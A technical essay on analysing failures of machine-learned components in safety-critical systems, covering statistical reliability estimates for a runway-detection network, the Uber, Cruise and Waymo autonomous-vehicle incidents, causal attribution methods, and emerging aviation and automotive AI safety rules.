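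Suppose that the network misses a sign in 10% of images and that confirming a sign takes detections in at least 6 of 12 images. If the misses are independent, the probability of failing to confirm a sign is the probability of 7 or more misses, about 5 × 10⁻⁵, so the network would comfortably meet the target.

But 12 images taken in little more than a second will share the same glare and the same dirt on the lens. If glare hides one sign in 100 in all 12 images, the system misses that sign however good the confirmation rule is, and the failure probability is at least 0.01, or 50 times the target. The average miss rate per image could still be exactly 10%. To calculate the risk, engineers therefore need to measure how often the network misses a whole sequence, as well as how often it misses a single image.

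Every test image of the runway network comes from the same simulator, which makes the test results dependent in a way that simulating more landings cannot fix. If the simulator draws wet concrete badly, all 26,396 images have the same flaw. *Formal and Practical Elements* (2023) describes demonstrating reliability over an entire operational domain as the key to approval in aerospace. If the tested domain is "images from this simulator", every real landing is outside it. By the worst-case rule of Kläs and colleagues, the network's failure probability on real landings is then 1 until someone shows that the simulated images represent real ones.

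### Do separately trained networks fail together?

Engineers could train the three runway networks separately, with different data and different random starting weights. Even then, they should not expect independent failures, because some images are harder for every network.

Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly trained network misreads image x. Averaged over all images, this gives the failure probability p of a single network. Two separately trained networks both misread x with probability θ(x)², and the average of this over all images is

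p² + variance of θ.

Averaged over all images, the networks fail independently only if every image is equally hard. Suppose that 1% of images are hard, that each network misreads 1% of those, and that no network misreads any other image. Each network's failure probability p is then 10⁻⁴, and if failures were independent, two networks would fail together with probability 10⁻⁸. The actual probability is 0.01 × 0.01² = 10⁻⁶, a hundred times higher, even though the two networks were trained independently.

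Knight and Leveson found the same pattern in separately written programs, but the extra versions still helped. In a 1997 analysis of the experiment's data, reported by Daniels and Tudor, Les Hatton estimated that a majority vote among three versions would fail five to nine times less often than a single version. Applied to the runway network, that factor would reduce 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ to roughly 1.3–2.3 × 10⁻⁵. This is close to the result with a tenth of the failures shared, and hundreds of times worse than with independent failures. Hatton's estimate comes from students' programs, so it is only a rough guide for neural networks.

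Knight and Leveson were more sceptical. In a 1990 reply to their critics, quoted by Daniels and Tudor, they wrote that claims of ultra-high reliability from multiple versions should count as unproven hypotheses until controlled experiments supported them.

The runway tests also hint that networks share difficulties. Both networks trained on night images had far higher errors at night than the daylight networks had in the light they were trained on. These errors are averages, so they do not show whether the two night networks misjudged the same images, or in the same direction.

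EASA asks applicants who duplicate a function to take particular care to get the expected improvement, for instance by checking that the errors are uncorrelated. This check is very hard to do for accurate networks. A network that fails on 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ of images makes about three unacceptable estimates in the whole runway test, which is far too few to determine whether a tenth of them are shared with the other network.

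Engineers could instead test the three networks together and count joint failures. If there are none in 26,396 images, the limit on joint failures is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per image, the same as for one network. To demonstrate a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁸ without assuming that the networks fail independently, engineers would need about 75 million independent images. Recording them at one a second would take nearly two and a half years.

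### Forecasting failures that the test did not contain

A small test may still give information about failures too rare to appear in it, for example by extrapolating from its largest errors. Suppose that one test image in 10 has an error above 1 metre, one in 100 has an error above 2 metres, and one in 1,000 has an error above 3 metres. If errors continue to become ten times rarer with each further metre, errors above 6 metres should occur once in a million images.

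The forecast depends on the rare failures having the same cause as the common ones. Suppose that one image in 100,000 shows a long shadow that produces an error of 7 metres. Errors above 6 metres would then be 11 times as frequent as forecast. A random test of 26,396 images would have a 77% chance of containing no such shadow, in which case the smaller errors would still fit the trend.

Engineers can do better if they know which rare condition to look for. Suppose that long shadows appear in one landing image in 1,000. The team collects 3,000 independent images with long shadows, and the network handles all of them correctly. With 95% confidence, it fails on at most one shadow image in 1,000, so shadows contribute at most

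10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶

to the failure probability per image. A random test would need about 3 million images to support the same claim about shadows. The gain depends on knowing how often shadows occur, and the team still has to test the rest of the operating domain.

Failures found in a test can suggest where to look next. Daniels and Tudor cite a study of a numerical software library in which about 80% of the components had no known defect, so an engineer who finds one defect should expect more in the same component. EASA's eighth step applies a similar idea to inputs, by looking for parts of the operating domain where high errors cluster. The extra images from such a search do not represent normal use, so engineers must weight them by how often the condition occurs, as in the example with shadows, or they will overestimate the failure rate.

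None of these methods can predict a failure from a condition that nobody has thought of and no test image contains. EASA therefore wants the calculation to continue after approval. Applicants must decide in advance which data to record in service and which results would show that an assumption no longer holds, such as a change in the kinds of images the cameras deliver. They can, for example, repeat the original analysis with the recorded data to check whether the component still meets its safety target.

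## How is a failure traced to its causes after it happens?

Data recorded in service also help investigators after an accident. Road vehicles have the longest public record of failures involving learned components, and the data from two American crashes are detailed enough to show the software's outputs second by second.

### The Uber crash in Tempe (2018)

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. Radar detected the woman first, and the car's later labels for her came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

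| Seconds before impact | Label for the woman | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still and moving along the next lane by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
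| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the software holds back hard braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and a gentle slowdown begins |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | The employee takes the wheel at 39 mph |

Developers of self-driving cars usually leave the labelling of objects to learned components. Here the labels were wrong and kept changing, and two ordinary design choices made this worse. Whenever a label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. Calculating a speed takes at least two positions, so the software treated a newly labelled object as stationary. If the label then stayed the same, the software predicted that the object would move as its class normally does. For vehicles and bicycles that meant along the lane, but the woman was walking across it.

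The NTSB's explanations of the wrong labels are not quite consistent. According to one passage, the software never labelled her a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk. According to another, it could identify pedestrians but did not expect them to cross outside a crosswalk. Neither explanation covers the training data.

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second, because a false alarm could otherwise make the car brake violently. After that second, another rule allowed hard braking only if it would prevent the collision, and by then braking could no longer prevent it.

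Uber relied on the employee to step in, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. Uber had recently cut the crew from two people to one, rarely checked the videos from its driver-facing cameras, and had no safety division. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. The NTSB also said that the pedestrian crossed unlawfully in front of the car, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement, but Uber trained its drivers to expect people to cross in the middle of a block.

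### The Cruise crash in San Francisco (2023)

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal, and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). Cruise (2024) later released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a partly blacked-out technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent counts time from the moment the Cruise car touched the woman:

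1. At −2.9 seconds the Nissan hit her. The Cruise car was in the next lane, and its software was tracking both of them but had not considered that they might collide.
2. At −0.78 seconds she landed in the Cruise car's lane. To avoid her, the car would have had to start braking by this moment.
3. At −0.3 seconds the software classified her correctly for the last time.
4. At −0.25 seconds it began to brake and steer away from an unidentified obstacle.
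5. At 0 the car hit her at 18.6 mph, and the software recorded a side impact.
6. At 1.78 seconds the car stopped.
7. At 1.83 seconds it set off again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.
8. At 5.8 seconds a mismatch between the wheel speeds triggered an immediate stop, and the car came to rest three seconds later.

The software misclassified a frontal impact as a side impact because the lidar could detect only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but after a side impact it was supposed to pull over to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so it drove on. It eventually stopped because one wheel was turning differently from the others, not because the software had recognised a person underneath.

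Exponent thought that a human driver would probably have hit the woman too, but would then have remained stopped. It also found that the changes in how the software labelled her did not contribute to the dragging. Cruise's collision software treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a pedestrian, so it would have responded the same way to a steady label. In Tempe, changing labels mattered because other code discarded the earlier positions each time the label changed.

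The next table is a rough division of what contributed to each outcome.

| | Tempe | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Learned components | Wrong and changing labels | No prediction of the first collision; poor tracking of the woman as she fell |
| Conventional code and maps | Discarded positions; delayed and then withheld hard braking | Wrong side of impact; pulling over instead of stopping; mislabelled lane edge |
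| People and organisations | Distracted employee; weak supervision; Volvo's braking switched off; unlawful crossing | Nissan driver; crossing against the signal |

Cruise's conduct after the crash made the facts harder to establish. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. Those who briefed regulators that day played or tried to play a video, but did not mention the dragging. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. California suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks later.

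Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not show intent to mislead. Smith (2024), in a comment for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions. Exponent depended on Cruise's data, software tools and employees, and did not have time to evaluate every relevant part of the software.

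### What counts as a cause?

Under the usual counterfactual test, a factor is a cause if, with everything else unchanged, the outcome would have been different without it. In Tempe, either an attentive employee or a working Volvo brake system would probably have prevented the death, so the absence of each counts as a cause.

The dragging in San Francisco had at least two causes inside the software. If the software had recognised a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop. If the map had shown the lane edge correctly, the car would apparently have judged its position acceptable and stayed there. Exponent calls the first mistake the root cause of the dragging and the second a contributing factor, although it also says that nobody can assign a single root cause to the incident as a whole. The counterfactual test gives no reason to rank either mistake above the other. An engineer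 might still rank the first higher because misidentifying the side of an impact could cause harm on any street, while the wrong lane edge affected one place on the map.

A test that removes one factor at a time can also miss causes. Uber's software had one rule that delayed hard braking and another that withheld it when a collision was unavoidable. Without the delay, the second rule would still have prevented hard braking. Without the second rule, hard braking would have begun 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to matter. Neither rule would therefore count as a cause under the test, even though together they kept the car from braking hard.

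Removing both rules would have helped a little. The car was then about 22 metres from the woman, travelling at 19.3 metres per second (43 mph). Another setting let its deceleration grow by only 5 m/s² each second. If braking had started at once, the car would have reached her after about 1.23 seconds at

19.3 − ½ × 5 × 1.23² ≈ 15.5 metres per second,

or 35 mph instead of 39. After the crash Uber raised that setting to 20, which by the same kind of calculation would have lowered the impact speed to about 24 mph. Investigators therefore need to test combinations of factors as well as single ones, much as analysts look for minimal cut sets in a fault tree.

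A trained model has far more factors to test. If the runway network misreads a shadow, removing any one of its 179,327 training images would probably change nothing. Removing all the images of a certain kind might correct the estimate, but so might removing a very different group, adding new images or using a larger network. The number lists that made a language model answer in German present the opposite difficulty, because removing any one of several ingredients prevented the behaviour.

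Training is also partly random, so if engineers retrain the network without the suspect images and the failure disappears, it might have disappeared anyway. To check, they need to train several networks with the images and several without. Suppose that 8 out of 10 networks fail with the images and 1 out of 10 fails without them. The images then make the failure much more likely, but they don't always lead to it, and it can happen without them.

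### Replaying the failure

The most direct way to run a counterfactual test is to replay the recorded sensor data through the software with one thing changed. Engineers should first replay the data unchanged to check that the failure recurs. It may not, because a different batch size or software library can slightly change the results of the arithmetic. Investigators have a better chance of reproducing a failure if they have a record of the software version, settings and hardware as well as the sensor data.

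A replay becomes less certain once the changed software acts differently. If the car brakes earlier, the recording no longer shows what its cameras would have seen, and a simulator has to fill in the rest. The woman in Tempe might also have walked differently, so Volvo simulated its own braking system with 20 variations of her walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, according to the NTSB. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but the British research group Thatcham repeated the situation on a closed course with a real Volvo and a moving dummy. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

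Uber also simulated the crash with its software from September 2018. The new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. By then Uber had changed several things, including the handling of earlier positions, the expectation that people may cross anywhere, and the braking rules. The simulation indicates that the changes together would have prevented this crash, but it does not show which of them were necessary. The engineers also knew the case they had to solve, so their success is little evidence of how the software would handle other pedestrians.

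For the runway network, an engineer could paint the long shadow out of an image. If the estimate then moves from 4 metres left to nearly zero, the shadow affected the estimate. But the editing may leave traces that no real image has, and the network might react to those instead. Photographs of the same runway with and without the shadow would be better evidence.

### Looking for a cause in the data and the network

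One wrong output is rarely enough to reveal a pattern, so engineers collect many and group them by what they have in common, such as darkness, rain or the type of object. A group with an unusually high error rate suggests where to look. Some groups will stand out by chance. If an engineer examines 200 groups that are all equally difficult, and flags any result that chance would produce one time in 20, about

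200 × 0.05 = 10

will look suspicious for no reason. Fresh data can show which groups are really worse.

The next step is to ask which training examples led to the errors. Retraining without each example in turn would take too long, so engineers estimate the result. For a model with weights θ trained on n examples, removing one example changes the weights by approximately

Δθ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ g.

Here g is the gradient, which describes how the loss on that example changes as the weights change, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply the average loss curves. Engineers can calculate the new output from the new weights.

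The simplest possible model shows where this works. It has one weight and always predicts the average label. Suppose that half of its 100 labels are 0 and half are 4, so it predicts 2. With half the squared error as the loss, H is 1 and g is the prediction minus the label. For one label of 4, the formula gives

(2 − 4) / 100 = −0.02,

and the true change is −0.0202. To remove all fifty labels of 4, an engineer might add up fifty such estimates and get −1. The true change is −2, because only zeros remain. The method is thus accurate for single examples, which seldom matter, and much less so for large groups, which often do. In neural networks H is also too large to calculate exactly, and training may not have reached the minimum that the formula assumes.

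Adding up the effects of separate examples also misses interactions between them. An investigator who scored the two sets of number lists separately would have found neither responsible for the failure.

Engineers can also apply the counterfactual test to parts of the network. They record the network's internal values for a failed image and for a similar image that it read correctly, then copy one value from the correct run into the failed one. If the output becomes correct, that value mattered for this failure. This is stronger evidence than finding that an artificial neuron is active whenever there is a shadow, since the network may not use that neuron for its estimate.

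The runway network has 32 neurons between input and output, so an engineer could quickly test each one and all 496 pairs. But there are over four billion possible combinations, and the networks in self-driving cars are much larger. One part can also hide the importance of another, as with Uber's two braking rules. An engineer who finds the neuron responsible still has to work out which change to the data or training would correct it without damaging something else.

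### Waymo and the school buses (2025–2026)

The definition of a systematic failure suggests that a design change will remove it. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, has tested this in public. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped for such buses and then drove past them.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this failure to two parts of the software. An older feature made the car move out of the way if it was blocking a priority vehicle, such as a bus. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that the car was blocking the bus, and the older feature made it drive on. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the release.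 It was a latent error in the sense of DO-178C, and the improved predictions exposed it.

The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October while investigating a rise in such events, and the company installed a correction in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

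The violations continued. According to School Bus Fleet, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo had assured it that updates were in place. Some of these cars may still have been waiting for the correction, but that cannot explain what happened the following year. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case from 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus in Austin and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. (Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.)

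These preliminary findings suggest a different failure sequence from the one in the recall. The software stopped the car and asked for help, and a person gave the wrong answer. Even a perfect repair of the old feature would not have prevented this failure. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reports a further case on 25 March.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, had been investigating Waymo since October 2025. In November 2026 it opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the correction.

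Most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the correction, but this does not prove that the correction failed. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the correction, and NHTSA's earlier investigation continued for almost a year afterwards. If there were 40 incidents in the first two months and 60 in the next twelve, most would have come after the correction even though the rate fell from 20 a month to 5. The total is not public, and the distance driven has probably changed, so outsiders cannot calculate the true rates. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

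For two other failures, Waymo restricted where its cars drive because it did not yet have a software fix. The cars could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, so the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, according to NHTSA's recall notice. They could also enter closed construction zones on freeways, and Waymo restricted freeway driving, according to a second NHTSA notice. Such limits can work before anyone has found the cause, as long as the company can detect the dangerous conditions.

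### What evidence does a fix need?

In conventional software, a programmer can often correct one line and check which other parts depend on it. Retraining a network changes most of its weights, so any output may change, and average accuracy doesn't show which ones did. Suppose a network makes 500 mistakes on 10,000 test images, and 400 after retraining. Retraining may have corrected 100 mistakes and changed nothing else, or it may have corrected 250 and introduced 150 new ones.

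Engineers can tell the two cases apart by running both versions on the same images and counting the corrected mistakes and the new ones. If retraining had made no real difference, the 400 changed images in the second case would split about evenly between the two, and the difference between the counts would have a standard deviation of √400 = 20. The actual difference of 100 is five times that, so the new network is almost certainly better on average. The team still needs to look at its 150 new mistakes, because a few could be more dangerous than all the old ones.

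Lee and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to find encounters in which ACAS X failed and the older TCAS did not. The runway networks show a similar trade-off between night and overcast images.

Adding correct data can also do harm. In one case, adding correctly labelled digits made a network rely on a white patch. An ordinary test set without the patch would not have revealed this, so comparing two versions of a network can miss a failure if the test cases don't trigger it.

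To show that a fix works, a team should reproduce the original failure with the old version, then run the new version on many variations of that failure, including some the developers have not seen. It should also list everything the new version gets wrong that the old one got right. If the fix involves retraining, the team should repeat the training a few times to check that the improvement was not luck. The version that goes into service needs its own tests, because each training run may produce different weaknesses.

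Experience in service has to supply the rest, and that takes time. Waymo's 12 citations fell within 51 days, a rate of about 0.24 a day. To show with 95% confidence that a correction has reduced this rate to a tenth, the company would need a period without any citations of about

3 / 0.024 ≈ 125 days,

with the same amount of driving near school buses. School holidays would not count. Citations are also an incomplete measure, because a car can pass a bus without anyone reporting it. Records from the cars themselves would be better, provided that the software recognises the bus and its signals correctly after the event, even if it did not do so at the time.

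## What do rules written for learned components require of failure analysis?

Aviation regulators want most of the evidence before a learned component first flies with passengers, and a plan for collecting the rest in service. They are still writing the requirements. In Europe, the most detailed text is guidance, and the rules are still a proposal. The main American alternative is still a research topic.

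### EASA's concept paper

EASA describes Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, as not yet definitive or detailed guidance. The agency can still make it binding on individual manufacturers by referring to it in the conditions for their certification projects. EASA reported in its AI roadmap of May 2023 that it was already using earlier concept papers this way.

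The analyst begins with an ordinary safety assessment, and the risk must be no higher than for an equivalent conventional system. EASA then adds four tasks: choosing performance measures, dealing with inputs outside the operating domain, classifying the sources of uncertainty, and listing the component's failure modes. The agency's nine-step probability calculation uses the performance measures. The other tasks are mostly qualitative.

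On failure modes EASA is brief. Applicants must draw up a taxonomy of the component's failures, then evaluate the possible failure modes and the means of detecting them. The agency supplies no list, so an applicant could start from the one in the ECSS handbook. The question of detection is the more useful part, as the runway system illustrates:

| Failure mode | Possible means of detection |
|---|---|
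| One unit sends no estimate | The flight management system notices the missing data |
| One unit sends a wrong estimate | Comparison with the other two units |
| An estimate jumps between two images | A check on how fast the aeroplane can move sideways |
| All three units are wrong by a similar amount | None among the cameras; an independent source such as satellite navigation |

EASA explicitly lists an FMEA of the learned item for only one group, the companies that support air traffic control with services such as navigation signals.

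EASA defines the operating domain twice, once for the whole system and once for the learned component. Suppose the runway system is approved for light fog, but the network was trained only on images of clear air. In light fog the system is still inside its domain but the network is not, so the software around the network must keep supplying position estimates from another source. If snow covers the runway and the approval does not include snow, the system cannot do its job. EASA then expects it to detect the condition and alert the crew, who follow a procedure that keeps the aeroplane safe.

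Detection can be simple when the inputs are a few numbers with stated limits, but EASA accepts that it can be much harder for images. Defining the domains is also difficult. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, notes that developers get no further guidance on how to do this and proposes a tabular language for it.

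Applicants must also list the sources of uncertainty and classify each as randomness in the data or as missing knowledge. EASA counts noisy labels and data-collection mistakes as randomness, which fits poorly when the mistakes are systematic. For example, if a surveyor recorded the centre line half a metre too far left, every label is wrong in the same direction, and engineers can remove the error by correcting the labels.

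The runway network's night error is also hard to classify because engineers do not know its cause, so they cannot tell whether it comes from noisy images or missing knowledge.

For monitoring in service, applicants set target values, thresholds and evaluation periods, and they collect enough data on accidents and near misses to look for root causes. Suppose the runway system's filters rejected images on 1% of test landings, and the applicant sets a threshold of 20 such landings in 1,000. If the rate is still 1% and landings are independent, the count will reach the threshold by chance in only about one period in 300. If the rate has risen to 3%, the count has about a 98% probability of reaching it. A wrong estimate that passes the filter would not be counted, so the applicant would also need an independent record of the aeroplane's position.

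### The proposed European rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA describes them as a response to part of the EU's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), they cover AI that assists people or works with them, but not advanced automation. A second proposal will apply the general framework to separate areas of aviation. EASA's terms of reference list the rules on air taxis, air traffic management and aerodromes among those affected.

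Nobody has to comply with EASA's proposed rules yet. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses as of September.

In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the flight training company CAE said that the proposal would require applicants to consider both traditional failure modes and new hazards specific to AI. EASA said that organisations would have to define performance indicators, detect deviations and keep records that investigators can use. The agency would limit how critical a learned component may be at first, and would not allow one to learn in service. Developers could retrain a component offline and introduce the new version as a controlled, documented change.

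The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers a "black box" unsuitable for safety systems if nobody can understand or track how it reaches its outputs. Taken literally, this would exclude most neural networks. For example, someone can read all 2,300 parameters of the runway network and still not know why it misjudged an image. EASA is less strict and asks for a level of explanation that suits the safety and operational context.

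In June 2026 EASA released a further draft of its guidance, Proposed Issue 03, and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds advanced automation, in which a person may be far away or absent. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from explicitly stated knowledge.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, describes how EASA treats the operating domain as a "proxy" for tracing behaviour to requirements. Engineers may be unable to show which requirement led to an output, but they can show that the output occurred within the declared conditions. This is of limited help to an investigator. The runway network's large night errors occur within its declared conditions, so checking the domain would not reveal a problem.

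The other idea is that EASA could give credit for a "net safety benefit", lowering a system's required assurance level by one step if the system makes flying safer overall. Suppose that, without the runway system, nobody survives a landing when both pilots are incapacitated, and that the system would steer off the runway in one such landing in 100. It would save the other 99 aeroplanes. But according to the blog post, the reduction never applies to the most catastrophic failure conditions, and incorrect steering is catastrophic. The runway system would therefore probably get no credit, even if it were switched on only when both pilots were incapacitated.

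### FAA policy and the overarching properties

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance contains principles and plans instead of detailed requirements. The agency intends to proceed in small steps, and it distinguishes components that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning.

Much of the detail should come from the delayed joint standard ARP6983, which EUROCAE calls ED-324. EASA also plans to use the progress of the group drafting it to complete its own list of acceptable methods.

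The FAA and NASA are also considering a different route for software that existing standards do not suit. An applicant would argue that the product has three "overarching properties":

- Intent: the defined behaviour is what people actually need from the product.
- Correctness: the product behaves as defined under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: anything in the product that the definition does not call for has no unacceptable effect.

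Ariane 5 is a good example of a product without innocuity. Its alignment function had no use after lift-off, and the rocket was lost because the function was still running.

For the runway network, the argument for intent would have to show that a distance and a heading are enough to steer by. The argument for correctness would need evidence that the network is accurate in all foreseeable lighting conditions, which the night results do not provide. Innocuity is the hardest property to argue for a network. Paul and colleagues need a complete list of failure conditions to argue for it, so much of the safety argument depends on the failure analysis.

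The approach gives applicants more freedom than DO-178C's list of objectives, but regulators have to judge whether each argument holds. Paul and colleagues had earlier tried it on a level D example, where the worst failure was minor and the operating conditions were fairly simple. When they chose the runway system as their next case, they gave the most weight to whether a network already existed and none to whether it had verification evidence. Their study therefore tests how to construct such an argument more than whether a real network could satisfy it.

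### Ladkin's criticism of TR 5469

In January 2024, ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on safety functions that use AI in any industry. It sorts AI technology into three classes: technology to which developers can apply existing safety standards as they are, technology that needs additional methods, and technology for which no known set of methods is enough. The report contains guidance but no requirements. Ladkin warns that this distinction may matter little in practice, because courts treat such documents as a guide to what the profession considers good practice.

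He objects mainly to the way TR 5469 divides an AI system into a model and an algorithm. The model contains the knowledge, and the algorithm uses it to produce an output such as a prediction. According to TR 5469, engineers can often assess the algorithm with the existing methods of IEC 61508.

Ladkin's counterexample is adaptive control. In 1989 the crew of United Airlines flight 232 lost all use of their control surfaces and had to steer with engine thrust. NASA later fitted an MD-11 airliner with a system in which a neural network translated the pilot's ordinary control movements into thrust commands. In the early 2000s NASA tested a modified F-15 fighter that a pilot could still fly normally after it lost some control surfaces.

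In Ladkin's diagram of such an aircraft, the model represents the state of the aircraft and its surroundings, and the controller replaces the algorithm. This controller contains a neural network and sends commands straight to the actuators, so a wrong output can cause harm directly. IEC 61508's existing methods are not enough for such a controller, and Ladkin concludes that TR 5469's scheme does not cover adaptive control. He adds that the document does not define "model" or "algorithm", although its scheme depends on both terms.

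A defender of TR 5469 could answer that Ladkin has put the boundary between model and algorithm in the wrong place. If "model" means the trained weights and "algorithm" means the code that multiplies inputs by them, the scheme fits the runway network and any controller with fixed weights. TR 5469 mentions prediction only as an example of an output, and Ladkin acknowledges that he did not explore others. This argument is weaker for NASA's MD-11, whose network kept adapting in flight, because the code that changes the weights affects safety directly.

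Even where this answer works, it does not help much with failure analysis. IEC 61508 would cover some routine arithmetic, but the failures that come from learning would all be in the weights.

Ladkin would assess a model by its accuracy and by whether it can give the reasoning behind its answers. He would also consider how precise its subject is, since an arithmetic question has a definite answer but "is this scan normal?" may not. He leaves open how to turn these properties into a measure of risk, which functional safety standards require.

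ISO and IEC have planned a successor, the technical specification TS 22440. Unlike TR 5469, it can contain requirements.

### What happens to random and systematic failures?

The clearest answer is in ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's specification for AI, which lists three sources of dangerous behaviour in an AI element: random hardware errors, systematic errors and output insufficiencies. Output insufficiencies extend the idea of functional insufficiency from ISO 21448. If a network misreads a shadow, engineers can record an output insufficiency and start work on it without first finding a mistake in the data or the code.

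Under UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, developers write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the whole product is acceptably safe. An independent assessor reviews it. The same argument covers broken hardware, design mistakes and gaps in training data. Developers also choose measurements to take in service that would show if one of their claims was false.

| Document | Date | Status | Random and systematic failures |
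|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's concept paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Guidance, binding only through individual projects | Stretches the split: only hardware fails at random, but learned components may need failure probabilities |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | January 2024 | Guidance for any industry | Keeps the framework of IEC 61508 and considers where it fits |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | December 2024 | Voluntary specification for road vehicles | Keeps both kinds and adds output insufficiencies |
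| UL 4600 | 2020, third edition 2023 | Voluntary standard for autonomous products | Covers both kinds but builds the argument around the safety case |
| Overarching properties | Under consideration in July 2026 | Research towards an alternative way to comply | Drops the split as a basis for approval |

The additional category in ISO/PAS 8800 suits emergent failures best, but a team could misuse it. If the developers of the network that learned to read a white patch as a 7 had recorded its wrong answers as an output insufficiency, they might never have looked for the wrong labels in the training data.

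### Do the limits on criticality and learning solve the problem?

EASA says it is excluding levels A and B for now because it has little experience with its own guidance and some of the hardest objectives still lack accepted methods. It will reconsider the limit as experience grows. Until then, designers also may not lower the assurance level of individual items within a learned component, although they sometimes can in a conventional system with a backup.

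The limit makes the evidence much easier to obtain. Suppose that each flight lasts two hours and ends with one landing. A limit of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour then allows 2 × 10⁻⁵ failures per landing, and by the 3/t rule engineers need

3 / (2 × 10⁻⁵) = 150,000 landings

without a failure. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each land four times a day would complete them in about a year. For a catastrophic condition the same fleet would need 1.5 billion landings, or about 10,000 years. Counting whole landings also avoids the mistake of treating consecutive images as independent tests.

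At level C, therefore, a trial could in principle measure whether a component is good enough, for example by running the system without letting it steer the aeroplane. Excluding level A only postpones the problem there. Experience at level C may show that a development method works well, but it cannot demonstrate the failure rate of 10⁻⁹ required at level A. EASA would still have to rely on judgement to approve level A components, as regulators do for conventional software.

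The limit also depends on analysts choosing the correct severity class. They may class a wrong output as major because they expect a pilot to notice it. Uber relied on an employee who was watching a television show, and Waymo's remote worker gave the wrong answer about the school bus. If the pilot is as unreliable as these two people, the wrong output may belong in a class that EASA excludes.

The ban on learning in service keeps the component that flies identical to the one engineers tested, so an investigator can replay a failure with the same weights. It does not prevent failures that are already in the weights when training ends. The runway network's night errors and the language model's hidden tendency to answer in German both come from ordinary offline training.

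Offline updates can also introduce failures. The school-bus failures began after Waymo released new software, not because a car had learned something on the road. Before approval, each update therefore needs the same kind of failure analysis as the original component.

The ban also has a drawback, because it excludes controllers that keep adapting in flight, as NASA's did on the MD-11. Such controllers might help a crew land a damaged aeroplane, a situation that engineers cannot fully represent in training data.

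Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects to approve the most autonomous systems, those that people cannot override, starting in 2050. These include the version of the runway system that operates without human supervision.
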